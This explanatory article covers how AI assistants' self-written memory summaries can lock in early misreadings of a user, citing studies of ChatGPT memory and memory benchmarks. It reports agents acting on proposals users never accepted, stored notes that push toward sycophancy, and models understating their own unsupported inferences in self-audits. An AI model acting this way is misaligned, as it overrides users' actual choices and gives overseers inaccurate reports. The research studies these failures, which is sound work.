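# How self-written memory summaries can lock in an agent's early misreadings of its user

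## What a self-written memory summary is, and what lock-in means

A large language model by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. If an assistant seems to know that a user teaches kindergarten or dislikes bullet points, software added that information to the model's input before it answered. Developers of AI assistants and agents increasingly let the model write this information itself. The model reads the user's past conversations and writes notes on who the user is and what they want, and the system adds those notes to the input when the next conversation starts. These notes are a *memory summary*. The unedited record of what the user and agent said and did is the *raw log*.

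A summary is much shorter than the log behind it, so writing one takes judgement, and some of the judgements will be wrong. Suppose a user has a deadline on Friday, and from Monday on she asks for one-line answers with just the command and no explanation. The agent stores "prefers brief answers". But she usually wants detail, and for months before that week she had asked the agent to explain its reasons at length. The stored line is a *misreading*, a stored claim about the user that is false or that the raw log does not support. It is also an *over-inference*, a claim that goes beyond the available evidence, because the log supports "wanted brief answers that week" but not a general preference.

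### The memory cycle

Her stored line travels through a cycle of six steps.

1. The user and the agent talk, and the system adds the conversation to the raw log.
2. *Extraction* picks statements out of the conversation for storage. This is where "prefers brief answers" comes into being.
3. *Consolidation* merges, rewrites or deletes what the system has already stored. The new line might replace an older one, say "likes worked examples", or sit next to it.
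4. Retrieval puts all or part of the stored text into the model's input for a new conversation.
5. The model answers with that text in view, and the answer comes out short.
6. The system adds the new exchange to the raw log, short answer included, and extraction runs on it in turn.

The last step makes a *feedback loop* possible, in which a system's output changes the data from which it later learns.

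Real systems implement these steps differently. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) tested a simple version built on Mem0, an open-source memory framework. The system cuts conversations into segments of at most 8,000 characters, and a small model, GPT-5-nano, reduces each segment to short standalone facts. A database indexes the facts by meaning. For each question, the system fetches the 20 facts closest in meaning to it, and a second model, GPT-5-mini, answers from those. Other designs keep one running profile and give the model the whole profile every time.

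*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates user-centric memory, which holds a person's goals, preferences and constraints, from agent-centric memory, which holds the agent's own experience of doing tasks. An experiment on agent-centric memory can show that repeated rewriting damages stored text, but it does not directly show that a wrong belief about a user persists.

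### Why systems summarise at all

A model can read only so much text at once, and Huang and colleagues note that one user's long-term history can exceed that limit. Context windows of a million tokens (the word fragments providers bill by) have eased the problem, so cost is probably the bigger concern now. In the Mem0 test, conversation histories averaged about 101,600 tokens and the facts extracted from them about 2,909, a reduction of roughly 35 to 1. Sending GPT-5-mini the whole history cost about 2.9 cents per request, while answering from retrieved facts cost about 0.13 cents, plus a one-time 4.4 cents for extraction. Providers steeply discount text they have recently processed, which makes resending the history cheaper, but the memory system still cost less after about ten turns.

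Summarising does not always save money. In *Total Recall at What Cost?*, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026) ran three memory systems through conversations of up to 400 turns. Depending on the system, the model and the length of the messages, memory became cheaper than resending everything as early as the first turn, or never did. Extraction and consolidation themselves require paid model calls. The obvious safeguard against lock-in, going back to the raw log at every rewrite, brings back much of the expense that led the developer to summarise.

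Another reason to use a summary is that models use long inputs unevenly, and their performance often drops when the relevant passage is in the middle. A short summary puts facts that are likely to be useful where the model will use them, but it does the same with any false claims it contains.

### ChatGPT's memory from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a small test in February, and the feature launched that April as "saved memories", a list of separate items. Users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself. One of OpenAI's examples was a preference for meeting notes with headlines, bullets and action items. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's later account of the feature, acknowledges that ChatGPT wrote these items only during a conversation and needed strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The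 items also went stale and could contradict one another. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT’s memory works* quotes OpenAI's example of a list with both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle".

In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that goes through a user's chat history and curates memories without being asked. Anthropic uses a similar name, "dreams", for a memory process of its own. Outsiders soon saw the result of OpenAI's process by prompting ChatGPT to print the hidden text at the start of its input. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, reproduces a section of that text labeled "assumed user preferences". His account had 15 such entries, and every confidence tag he saw had the value "high". A model can invent details when it prints its own instructions, though Rehberger checked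 his findings on two accounts. In that format the hurried user's entry would read "User prefers brief answers. Confidence=high", even though it was based on only one week in spring.

In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and getting one with a "Half Moon Bay" sign in the background, because the same profile contained the town where he lives. The stored fact was correct, but he had no use for it in the picture. When he read through his profile, he thought the选择 of details was fairly good, which suggests that these summaries aren't mostly junk. He noticed the sign easily and had it removed with one more message, but an answer that is three paragraphs too short is harder to notice because it looks like an ordinary answer.

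OpenAI began rolling out the rebuilt version on 4 June 2026 (*Release Notes*, 2026). Instead of a list, ChatGPT now keeps a prose profile in categories such as work, hobbies and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. The system updates the profile automatically, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Users can read and correct a summary of the profile, but OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, warns that the summary leaves out some of what ChatGPT may draw on.

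OpenAI tests ChatGPT's memory against three goals. ChatGPT should carry useful context forward, so that a diver who has described her camera once can ask what fits "my photography setup". It should follow preferences and constraints, so that a vegetarian gets vegetarian meal plans. It should also stay current, so that a note about a party planned for next Saturday is updated by Sunday. To test recall, OpenAI writes prompts that require a fact about the user and rewards answers that use the fact correctly. It compared the 2024 list, the 2025 combination of list and dreaming, and the 2026 system, and reports gains in recalling facts and applying preferences, and "a substantial lift" where the passage of time changes the right answer.

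All of these examples begin with something true that the user said. "Prefers brief answers" could do well on a preference test like this if the tester assumed the stored line was true, since the answers do come out brief. To catch the error, a tester would have to start from the log and check whether the line belonged in the summary. OpenAI may well run such tests internally, since it lists correctness among the problems it set out to fix, but none of the three published goals is a test of this kind.

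### What counts as lock-in

*Lock-in* means that a misreading survives evidence that would have corrected a reader of the full raw log. We can test for it by asking the same model the same question twice, once with the memory summary and once with only the raw log (the *full-log baseline*). For example, after the deadline has passed, the user might ask how a database index works. The model explains it properly when it has the log but sends only two sentences when it has the summary. If that difference persists as evidence of her real preference accumulates in the log, the misreading has locked in.

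A simple update rule shows how this can happen:

*new summary = consolidate(old summary, extract(latest conversation))*

Information from before the latest conversation reaches the new summary only through the old one. The new summary won't reflect the months in which the user welcomed long explanations unless an earlier update recorded them. Dreaming may be less prone to this loss, since OpenAI describes it as drawing on many conversations, but the description doesn't make clear how much each run rereads the original chats.

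Several other failures feel much the same to the user as lock-in. In a one-off error, the agent misjudges a single question and replies too curtly, but it stores nothing, so the error doesn't carry over to the next conversation. In slow correction, the agent stores a mistaken line but eventually drops it. For example, the model might return to detailed answers after two ordinary conversations when it reads the log, but after five when it reads the summary. No natural boundary separates very slow correction from lock-in, so anyone who wants to measure lock-in has to say beforehand how much contrary evidence should have been enough to correct the misreading.

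Forgetting is harder to distinguish from lock-in. If consolidation drops "likes worked examples", the model will also do worse with the summary than with the log, even if everything in the summary is true. Deleting the suspect line usually shows which problem it is. If the model then gives detailed answers again, the line was causing the harm. Otherwise, the summary is missing something the model needs.

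The user herself may also change. She might take a job that leaves no time for long answers, in which case "prefers brief answers" becomes true and should stay. The opposite change produces a *stale memory*, a stored claim that was once true but no longer is. A stale memory counts as lock-in only once the log, or the date alone, provides enough evidence to reveal the change. Without such evidence, someone who read the whole log would be wrong too.

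### Why the raw log is the right comparison

Keeping the model and the log the same isolates the effect of summarising. Scoring the agent against the truth about the user would blame the summary for missing things the user never showed the agent. Comparing it with a different model would confuse memory with ability. In the 400-turn cost study's separate accuracy test, for example, Mem0 got between 21 and 32 percent of questions right with one small open model and about 50 percent with another.

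The Mem0 test in *Beyond the Context Window* comes close to this design, with GPT-5-mini answering in both conditions.

| Benchmark | What it tests | From extracted facts | From the full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | Recall, updates and dates over histories of about 100,000 tokens | 49.0% | 82.4% |
| LoCoMo | Questions about ten long dialogues | 57.7% | 92.9% |
| PersonaMem v2 | Consistency with a user's personal details | 62.5% | 69.8% |

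The gap is large on the first two benchmarks and much smaller on the one about personal attributes, which is closest to the running example. None of these results measures a rate of lock-in, because Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit attribute the difference to details lost in compression, which is forgetting, and nobody planted a misreading to see whether it would survive. Part of the gap may also come from GPT-5-nano, the weaker model that did the extracting.

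The full-log baseline can also fail. On LongMemEval, a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored only 48.2 percent when given the whole history, slightly below the Mem0 system. A tester using such a model could find no difference between summary and log and conclude that the summary was harmless, when the model had failed to use the evidence in either. So the tester first has to confirm that the model corrects itself when it reads the full log.

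### Four conditions

A misreading locks in only if four things hold, and a builder who reliably breaks one of them has prevented it.

1. An error enters. Extraction turns one unusual week into "prefers brief answers", with no date and no mention of the deadline.

2. The error survives rewriting. Each consolidation keeps the line, possibly in firmer words than before. *Provenance*, the link from a stored claim to the log passages it came from, would let a later update check it. In 2024 OpenAI told users that ChatGPT's memories were not linked to specific conversations; ChatGPT can now show some of the sources behind an answer. An *expiry rule*, which weakens, removes or re-checks a stored claim after a set time or event, would force the check to happen.

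3. The error shapes behaviour. Retrieval has to bring the line into the model's input, and the model has to act on it. A false line that never affects an answer is clutter. Overly short answers are a mild result. A stored "responds well to encouragement" could push the agent towards *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the cost of accuracy or sound advice.

4. Correction fails to arrive or to take effect. The user may not know the line exists, and may put the thin answers down to a worse model. Or she asks for more detail, the agent supplies it in that conversation, and the stored line stays as it was. If she stops asking altogether, the log gains no new evidence against the line, and the full-log baseline has only the months before the deadline to go on.

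## Deciding what to record: how a misreading gets in

Extraction decides both what to store and how to word it. For the hurried user, it stored "prefers brief answers" when "asked for one-line answers this week" would have been accurate. Errors like this are hard to spot afterwards because anyone who checks the source will find real sentences that seem to support the claim. Errors also tend to accumulate from one stage to the next, according to *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark that scores extraction, updating and answering separately.

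### Four ways a false claim enters

An agent can record a passing mood as a trait. For example, a user might write "I'm frustrated right now" when a program won't run, and the agent might store "is easily frustrated". *Fortunate Recall* (2026), a design for a memory system, avoids this by having no category for emotions. It files a frustrated message about a work deadline under obligations, and the emotion only raises that category's priority briefly.

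An agent can record a request as a preference. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who asked for "bands like Nirvana", after which ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." The user may well like Nirvana, but people also ask for such lists on behalf of a friend or for a party. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark on how memory affects the variety of a model's answers, uses a model to filter out candidate preferences that reflect only a transient emotion or a one-off request for help.

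Extraction can turn a specific preference into a general one. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes an invented conversation in which an assistant offers to turn on video for future calls and the user answers, "Yeah, for calls with Leah only." If extraction stores this as "prefers video calls", the agent will also turn on video for calls with the user's editor.

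Finally, an agent can record its own suggestion as the user's choice. In another conversation from the same benchmark, the assistant suggested buying audiobooks read by the author rather than by a celebrity. The user didn't respond to the suggestion and asked, "When does my passport expire?" LangMem, a memory library, stored that the user prefers author-narrated audiobooks and added that the user had chosen one. When the user later wanted another audiobook, all four models in the test followed the supposed preference without checking.

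"Prefers brief answers" turns a request into a taste and also loses the limit on it, which was the week of the deadline.

### What ChatGPT stored about 80 users

To see what a real product records, Dash and colleagues analysed the chat histories of 80 regular ChatGPT users, who had obtained their data under EU privacy law and donated it for research. The histories of 65 users contained memories, 2,050 in total.

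ChatGPT had created 96 percent of these memories without being asked. The researchers searched the messages that triggered the memories for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that", and found them in only 84 cases. A word search misses requests phrased in other ways, but a larger audit, Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, found signs of an explicit request in only 0.6 percent of 12,112 memories from 766 users. That analysis is preliminary, and a language model did the labelling. Garimella's first example of a harmless, typical memory is "User prefers concise answers."

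GPT-4o labelled about 52 percent of the 2,050 memories as having psychological content, meaning references to desires, intentions, emotions, beliefs or other mental states. Desires, which include preferences and goals, appeared in 73 percent of these memories and emotions in only 14 percent. Dash and colleagues infer that ChatGPT favours lasting information over passing states, as OpenAI's policy intends. But the labels depend on how ChatGPT worded each memory. "Prefers brief answers" counts as a lasting desire even if the user only wanted brief answers during one bad week, so a low count of emotions can't show that few passing states were recorded.

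In the study, an average of 84 percent of a memory's words also appeared in the user's history, which included memories that ChatGPT had written earlier. The abstract instead presents this figure as the share of memories that are "grounded" in what users said. When the researchers compared each memory with only the message that triggered it, the overlap fell to 47 percent.

High overlap suggests that ChatGPT mostly uses its users' vocabulary, but it is weak evidence that the users made the claims. "User likes Nirvana" would score well in any long history where "likes" and "Nirvana" both appear anywhere. Counting earlier memories makes the test even weaker, because a misreading from March can then help support another one in April.

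In a second measurement, GPT-4o rated how well each memory followed from the same history. It rated 77 percent as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logically inferred, and the remaining 9 percent as either weakly supported (5 percent) or unsupported (4 percent). Two of the researchers checked a sample of 50 and agreed with the model about 94 percent of the time.

That figure could be too high or too low. Some low-rated memories may be accurate but based on uploaded files that the judge couldn't see. Some misreadings may also have passed, because a memory can paraphrase one message fairly and still be wrong about the user. For example, the hurried user's requests support "prefers brief answers" reasonably well unless they are read alongside messages from the months before.

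All of this describes the older list of saved memories, which OpenAI began replacing four months after the study came out in February 2026. The error rate of the newer prose profile could be lower or higher.

### How models fill gaps about a user

With real users, nobody knows exactly what information the model had about them. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) controlled this by inventing 150 users and giving the model exactly three facts about each. One user is a software engineer at a Seattle startup who went rock climbing last weekend and whose cat knocked over a coffee. The model then performed six tasks for each user, such as writing a dating profile or choosing a birthday present. The benchmark, called MirageBench, produced 143,616 claims about users from 12 models.

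A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted every claim into one of four categories:

- *Grounded* claims restate something the user said.
- *Reasonable* claims go one common-sense step further.
- *Stereotype* claims rest on the user's job or social group, with no evidence about the individual.
- *Fabricated* claims have no basis in the three facts.

The over-inference rate is the share of claims classed as stereotype or fabricated. Only the three facts count as evidence, so a claim can be true of the invented user and still be unsupported. A human labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's decisions, and agreed with the judge 95 percent of the time on whether a claim was an over-inference.

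The share of unsupported claims ranged from 35 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Fabrications were about three times as common as stereotypes. The task mattered more than the model. Claims were unsupported 58 percent of the time when models described the user's home, 48 percent when they wrote a letter of recommendation and 27 percent when they chose a birthday present. A present can build on something the user mentioned, such as a chalk bag for a climber. But when the models knew only about a user's work, climbing and cat, they had no information about the home, and they gave the software engineer a modern, functional apartment. A letter of recommendation has to praise particular achievements, so the models added the leadership and mentoring that such letters usually mention.

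These rates don't measure the error rate of a memory system. The benchmark counts a claim as an over-inference even when the task presupposes it, such as "wants to meet someone" when a user asks for a dating profile. The claims also come from answers, and extraction is a different task. When the researchers asked the models to list what they could infer about the user and explain their reasoning, which is much closer to extraction, the judge found only 0.7 to 4.6 percent of the claims incorrect.

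The invented claims can still reach the memory summary, because the agent's answers go into the raw log. If the agent writes that the user loves minimalist design, and extraction doesn't track who wrote what, the next summary may include this as a fact about the user.

Sun and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which the models kept notes. Two invented users each sent eight messages, and the model updated its memory after every message. GPT-5.5 rose from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first message to 125 after the eighth, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed at about 15. The share of entries removed from one round to the next ranged from 0.4 percent for GPT-5.5 to 82 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5.4-nano largely replaced its notes each time, which would have thrown out good entries with the bad, so its high removal rate isn't a sign of careful correction.

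The researchers saw no case in which a model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it. GPT-5.5 recorded "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept it after the user described, in the seventh, visiting a big city for fun for the first time. This evidence comes from only two users, so it is little more than anecdotal. The models also had instructions to leave earlier entries alone unless a new message directly contradicted them, which explains much of the growth. It explains the lifestyle entry less well, because the instructions arguably allowed the model to remove it.

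Sun and colleagues tested whether models can flag their own guesses by asking each one to sort the claims in its answers into the same four categories. Qwen3-8B reported an over-inference rate of 13 percent, while the judge found 49. Kimi K2.5 reported 58 percent, while the judge found 43. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.60, so the models that reported the least over-inference tended to do the most of it. The confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so the true correlation could be zero, but even then self-reports would be useless for choosing between models.

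Self-reports are more reliable for comparing answers from the same model. Given two of a model's answers, one with an above-median rate of unsupported claims and one without, the model's own audit ranks them correctly 58 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the model. That is accurate enough to help filter claims before storage, at least with the better models.

### Suggestions the user never accepted

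The audiobook example comes from a benchmark that tests whether agents can tell a proposal the user accepted from one the user ignored. Chen and colleagues call this ability *grounding awareness*. (They use "grounding" to mean reaching an agreement in conversation, whereas Dash and colleagues use it to mean support in the text.) Each of their 160 scenarios involves a standing arrangement that the assistant might propose, such as saying yes to invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. Each scenario has five versions, for 800 test instances in total: the user accepts the proposal, ignores it, accepts it within limits, accepts it and later changes it, or never receives it. Each version includes a history of 18 sessions over several months, followed by a request to which the arrangement would apply.

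The main measure, *sensitivity*, pairs the accepted version with the ignored one. The agent should act directly if the user accepted the proposal and ask first if the user ignored it. A pair counts only if the agent gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero.

Across combinations of four memory systems and four models, sensitivity never exceeded 0.23. The same models did no better with the full history, where the highest score was 0.14, so the summary alone doesn't explain the failure. Going back to the raw log won't help an agent that doesn't notice from the log that the user never said yes.

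What the systems store still differs a great deal. The researchers audited the stored text to see whether it preserved the difference between accepted and ignored proposals. It did so in 94 percent of pairs for A-Mem, which kept the original exchange in the case they describe, and in 63 percent for MemOS, 24 percent for Mem0 and 14 percent for LangMem. A follow-up with 40 scenarios looked at the proposals each system retained, and counted how many it had worded as a general preference of the user:

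| Memory system | User agreed explicitly | User went along without agreeing | User ignored the proposal | User agreed within limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 83% | 22% | 10% | 42% |
| MemOS | 57% | 5% | 2% | 21% |
| LangMem | 84% | 79% | 77% | 90% |

LangMem, which produced the audiobook entry, barely distinguishes between the four cases. MemOS almost never turns an ignored proposal into a preference, so the error isn't inherent in automatic extraction. But even MemOS omits the limit about a fifth of the time in the last column, which shows the "calls with Leah only" problem.

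Chen and colleagues also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each with two models. The agents stored between 22 and 65 percent of ignored proposals, and recorded 86 to 100 percent of those they stored as confirmed information or a fact about the user. Multiplying the two rates for each pairing of agent and model shows that between about a fifth and three fifths of all ignored proposals ended up in memory as something the user had established.

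Real conversations are less clear-cut than the benchmark. The researchers examined 395 assistant proposals in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. Users explicitly agreed to 7 percent of them, ignored 24 percent, and went along with 41 percent without saying yes. If an assistant offers to register a user for a class, the user might reply, "Email me the schedule and the address." That user probably wants this booking but has said nothing about future ones.

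The proposed remedy, the *Grounding Layer*, works on top of an existing memory system. After each session, a model updates a ledger of arrangements. Each entry records who proposed the arrangement, whether the user accepted it, what limits apply, and which dialogue shows this. Before the agent takes a consequential action, such as sending a message or buying something, one check compares the action with the ledger and a second searches the original dialogue for anything the ledger missed.

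Sensitivity improved in all ten combinations of model and memory system that the researchers tried. With Qwen and LangMem, it rose from 0.21 to 0.51. The best combination reached 0.56, which means it still failed on 44 percent of pairs. Agents also took far fewer actions that the user hadn't approved. The ledger may not account for all of the improvement, however. The researchers compared it with a version that ran the same kind of authorization checks and could read the original dialogue but kept no ledger. With MemOS as the memory system, DeepSeek did clearly better with the ledger than with that version, but Qwen did not do significantly better.

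### Conditions that disappear from the stored text

Chen and colleagues' scoped proposals lose their limits when a system stores them. In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) isolate this kind of loss using short essays about fictional characters, each essay containing a rule with a condition. In one, a craftsman named Thorne builds clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. One memory system recorded that Thorne builds the figures and keeps a motivation chart on the wall, but omitted the threshold. When asked whether he would start a figure with his motivation at 5 out of 10, the answering model hedged, although the correct answer was no.

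To measure such errors, GPT-5-mini checks the entire memory store for the fact. It classifies the case as a storage error if no trace of the fact remains, and as a *summary error* if a trace remains but a critical detail or the severity is lost, as when "deathly allergic to peanuts" becomes "allergic to peanuts". Human labels matched the model's classification in 98 percent of 364 cases.

The harder version of the test spreads the rule over three separate sentences, which the system has to combine. All four memory systems over-compressed these essays, either changing the meaning or dropping the detail that mattered. A stronger internal model mostly didn't help, and sometimes hurt because the notes became wordier.

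Since the essays are about invented characters, the results can't show how often a real user's preferences lose their conditions. The hurried user is probably a harder case than Thorne, because she may never have stated the condition on her preference, "while I have a deadline".

Garg and colleagues also tried storing every conversation verbatim, which rules out summary errors because nothing is summarized. This did relatively well on the conditional rules. It did worst on questions that need several scattered facts, because the search often failed to retrieve them all. Keeping the exact words therefore moves some of the errors from recording to retrieval. Verbatim storage was also among the systems that used the most tokens.

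### What the recorder can do

The strictest policy is to store only what the user stated. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) describes a way to enforce it. The system matches each new memory to the most relevant turn in the dialogue and tests whether the memory follows from that turn. If it doesn't, a model breaks the memory into single facts, tests each one, and corrects or discards those that fail. This process would probably correct or discard a memory such as "is easily frustrated."

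Recording only what users say loses what they show without saying. About a third of the claims in MirageBench were reasonable one-step inferences, and so were many of the 14 percent of ChatGPT memories that GPT-4o rated as logically inferred. A strict recorder leaves these out, so users have to spell out preferences that a human assistant would have picked up. The policy also doesn't stop every misreading. If the user had typed "I prefer short answers" on the Wednesday before her deadline, "prefers brief answers" would pass, because the check looks only at that turn, which supports it. A record of the user's words alone can also omit the reply that corrected the user. Sun and colleagues cite research in which memory systems preserved misconceptions and discarded the clarifying context.

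A second policy is to store inferences but mark them. Sun and colleagues suggest labelling every entry as stated, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence, and treating unlinked inferences as hypotheses. *HabitusMem* (2026) keeps similar records, with fields for evidence, scope and status. The distinction may also matter to users. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that people may accept a system keeping what they told it and still object to what it concluded about them.

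Marked entries are longer, and the mark has to survive every later rewrite. The answering model also has to act on it. Chen and colleagues tested whether models do so by giving them the assistant's earlier proposals, first alone and then with a note on whether the user had accepted each one. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek's sensitivity rose from 0.07 to 0.73, but Gemini's stayed near zero. A mark is also informative only if it varies between entries, and the confidence tags in Rehberger's ChatGPT profile were all "high".

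The third policy is to wait for repeated evidence. A single request for bands like Nirvana stays in the log, and the system stores a taste only after a second or third request on a different occasion. This makes the assistant appear forgetful for the first few weeks, and the system has to keep a list of candidates in the meantime.

Repetition can also mislead. The hurried user asked for one-line answers from Monday to Friday, so a rule that requires five requests would store the misreading by the weekend, even though all five had the same cause. A better rule would count separate situations rather than messages, but then the recorder has to judge which situations are separate, and models aren't yet good at judging what belongs in memory. *ConMem* (2026) tests each candidate memory by simulating how it would affect future conversations. On a benchmark of 1,079 memories, it decided correctly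 75 percent of the time, or 64 percent when each type of decision counted equally.

Some facts should be recorded the first time the user mentions them. A recorder that stores a peanut allergy only after three mentions is dangerous. A builder whose system waits for repetition therefore has to list the exceptions in advance and accept more false entries in those categories.

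## Rewriting the summary: what happens to an error over many updates

An entry can be accurate when the system stores it and become a misreading later, because consolidation keeps changing the text. Suppose that on the Friday of the hurried user's deadline, extraction correctly stored "asked for one-line answers this week because of a deadline". Whether the entry is still accurate in June depends largely on what the model reads each time it updates the summary.

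### Three ways to update a summary

A system can *append* new notes and leave the old ones unchanged. By June, the store then contains both the note from the deadline and a later one, "asked for a full explanation of database indexes". The model can weigh them against each other if retrieval finds both. But the store keeps growing, and contradictory notes accumulate, such as those about the marathon and the sprained ankle in OpenAI's example.

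A system can *rewrite* its summary, which means the model reads the current version and the newest material, then writes a new version that replaces the old one. *From Passive Retrieval to Active Memory Navigation* (2026) includes a prompt of this kind, with instructions to revise the existing profile "rather than rewriting from scratch", keep stable information that is still useful, stay within 2,000 characters, and not speculate. But the model receives only the old profile and the topic notes that have changed since the last update, so it can't check an old line against the conversation behind it.

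A system can *rebuild* the summary by setting the old one aside and writing a new one from the raw log. An error in May's summary then can't carry over directly into June's, although the model may misread the same conversations the same way again.

### How "this week" disappears

Under rewriting, the user's entry might go through these versions:

- 15 May: "Asked for one-line answers this week because of a deadline."
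- 22 May: "Asks for one-line answers when working to a deadline."
- 5 June: "Prefers brief answers."

By 22 May the words "this week" are out of date, so the model has to change them. It could replace them with the dates, but it describes one week's request as a habit, which is a reasonable guess that goes beyond what the log shows. By 5 June the profile also has to include a new project and a holiday, and the model shortens the line to make room. Neither edit looks careless on its own. At the June update, nothing in the model's input shows that the request lasted five days.

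Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, measured this kind of change in memories that models wrote from long conversations. They counted two kinds of error: changing when something happened (timing errors) and changing whether it was planned, uncertain or real (status errors). With Gemma as the writer, timing errors rose from 8.4 percent of memories at extraction to 69.7 percent by the fourth round of consolidation, and status errors rose from 15.8 to 78.1 percent. With Qwen, timing errors rose from 7.0 to 91.1 percent and status errors from 12.0 to 92.6 percent.

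In one of the paper's examples, Sharon Brown *aspires* to set up a sports academy, but the stored memory has her "actively building" it. The hurried user's line changed in a similar way, as both rewrites drop the words that made the original claim modest.

The size of the increase is hard to interpret because the set of memories, the writer's settings and the number of cited passages also changed from round to round. Liu and Zhao call the trend descriptive rather than causal. Still, of the evidence on repeated rewriting, theirs is the closest to memory about a person.

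An earlier version of ChatGPT had a similar problem. It often recorded the relevant evidence early and then altered it while compressing the history, according to an error analysis from the LongMemEval benchmark cited in *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026).

The model often drops a statement altogether. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes an 88-turn conversation containing 20 project decisions, each mentioned once, such as using Python 3.11 because the client hadn't upgraded. After three rounds of summarising the summary, 46 percent of the decisions were still correct and 53 percent were gone. All 20 departed from common practice, so an agent that had lost one would tend to make the usual choice instead. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) reports a similar test in which 36.8 percent of the tested information survived three rounds of compression, each about six to one.

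These two results are about forgetting, which causes a misreading when the lost words limited a claim, as with "calls with Leah only".

A builder can ask the model to keep such words. The consolidation prompt in *TiMem* (2026) tells the model to preserve numbers, quantifiers and modifiers in their original wording. This instruction is easy to add, but it can only protect a limit that the extraction step recorded.

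Repeated consolidation can also improve a memory. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Before You're Asked*, built a system that writes test questions about its own memory in the background, finds where retrieval fails, and repairs the notes involved. It lowers the ranking of unhelpful notes instead of deleting them, so a later cycle can restore them. On questions about long dialogues, it scored about four points higher than the best competing system. That score measures how well the answers match the expected ones, so it can't show whether the repairs added false claims to the notes.

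### Updating in one pass or as a stream

The most detailed experiments on repeated rewriting are in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The memories in these experiments contain lessons about tasks and nothing about users. The agents do household chores in a text simulation called ALFWorld, shop on a mock website, or solve ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. After some tasks, a model turns the records of what happened into written lessons, which the agent reads before the next task.

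The researchers gave the model the same records in two ways. In the one-pass condition, it read the whole collection and wrote the lessons in a single update. In the streamed condition, it received the records in batches and revised its lessons after each batch, as a deployed agent would. On ALFWorld, streaming lowered task success by 17 to 38 percentage points compared with one pass. Since the records were identical, the drop must come from how the model processed them.

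In the main test, GPT-5.4 first solved 19 puzzles without any memory. It then wrote lessons from those same puzzles, with access to the correct solutions. It solved 18 of the 19 after a one-pass update, but only 10 after ten rounds of updating its lessons puzzle by puzzle.

Zhang and colleagues contradict themselves about this result. In the abstract they write that GPT-5.4 fails on 54 percent of the puzzles, but in the introduction they write 46 percent. The introduction is right, because their table of repeated runs shows a drop from 100 to 54 percent. Since 10 out of 19 is about 53 percent, 54 percent is roughly the share the model still solved.

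One run on 19 puzzles is a small sample, and the researchers repeated it ten times. The streamed condition averaged 55.8 percent and the one-pass condition 70.0, a gap of 14 points instead of 42. The one-pass score was also well below 100, but that doesn't necessarily mean the lessons did harm. The researchers had picked puzzles the model had already solved, and a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it on another try.

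A wider test used 33 puzzles, again with ten runs. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5 percent without memory, 55.1 percent after one round of consolidation and 38.5 percent after ten. The runs without memory also determined which puzzles entered the set, so 58.5 is probably a little high. The drop from 55.1 to 38.5 is more convincing, because the model had memory in both cases and the main difference was nine more rounds of consolidation.

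### Letting the model manage its own memory

A fixed updating routine might hold back a capable model, so Zhang and colleagues gave four models a general coding agent and let them freely inspect, revise and delete their own notes. The table shows the percentage of 50 puzzles each model solved.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
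| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models improved at first and then declined. According to the researchers' caption, every model fell to its no-memory level or below, but Claude Sonnet 5 was still eight points above that level after 400 steps of imperfectly maintaining its notes.

The "best score" column also exaggerates the decline somewhat, because it lists the highest of several noisy measurements, which tends to be a lucky one. GPT-5.5's peak was one puzzle above its starting score. Its final score was five puzzles below its starting score, which is harder to attribute to luck, as is GLM 5.2's loss of half its peak. Newer models are now in use and may do better.

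The decline also appeared in seven published memory frameworks, each of which fell below its peak in at least one setting. They include Mem0, LangMem and Letta, which developers also use to store information about users. The size of the drop varied widely, and LangMem with Claude Sonnet 5 had none on the shopping task.

### Which part of an update does the damage

To separate the possible causes, Zhang and colleagues gave the model the same puzzles in the same order and restricted what it could see or do at each update. Except for the no-memory baseline, all scores below are for GPT-5.4 after 400 steps, with an update after every puzzle.

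| What the model could do | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6% |
| Rewrite existing notes in place | 43.2% |
| Append new notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Append new notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

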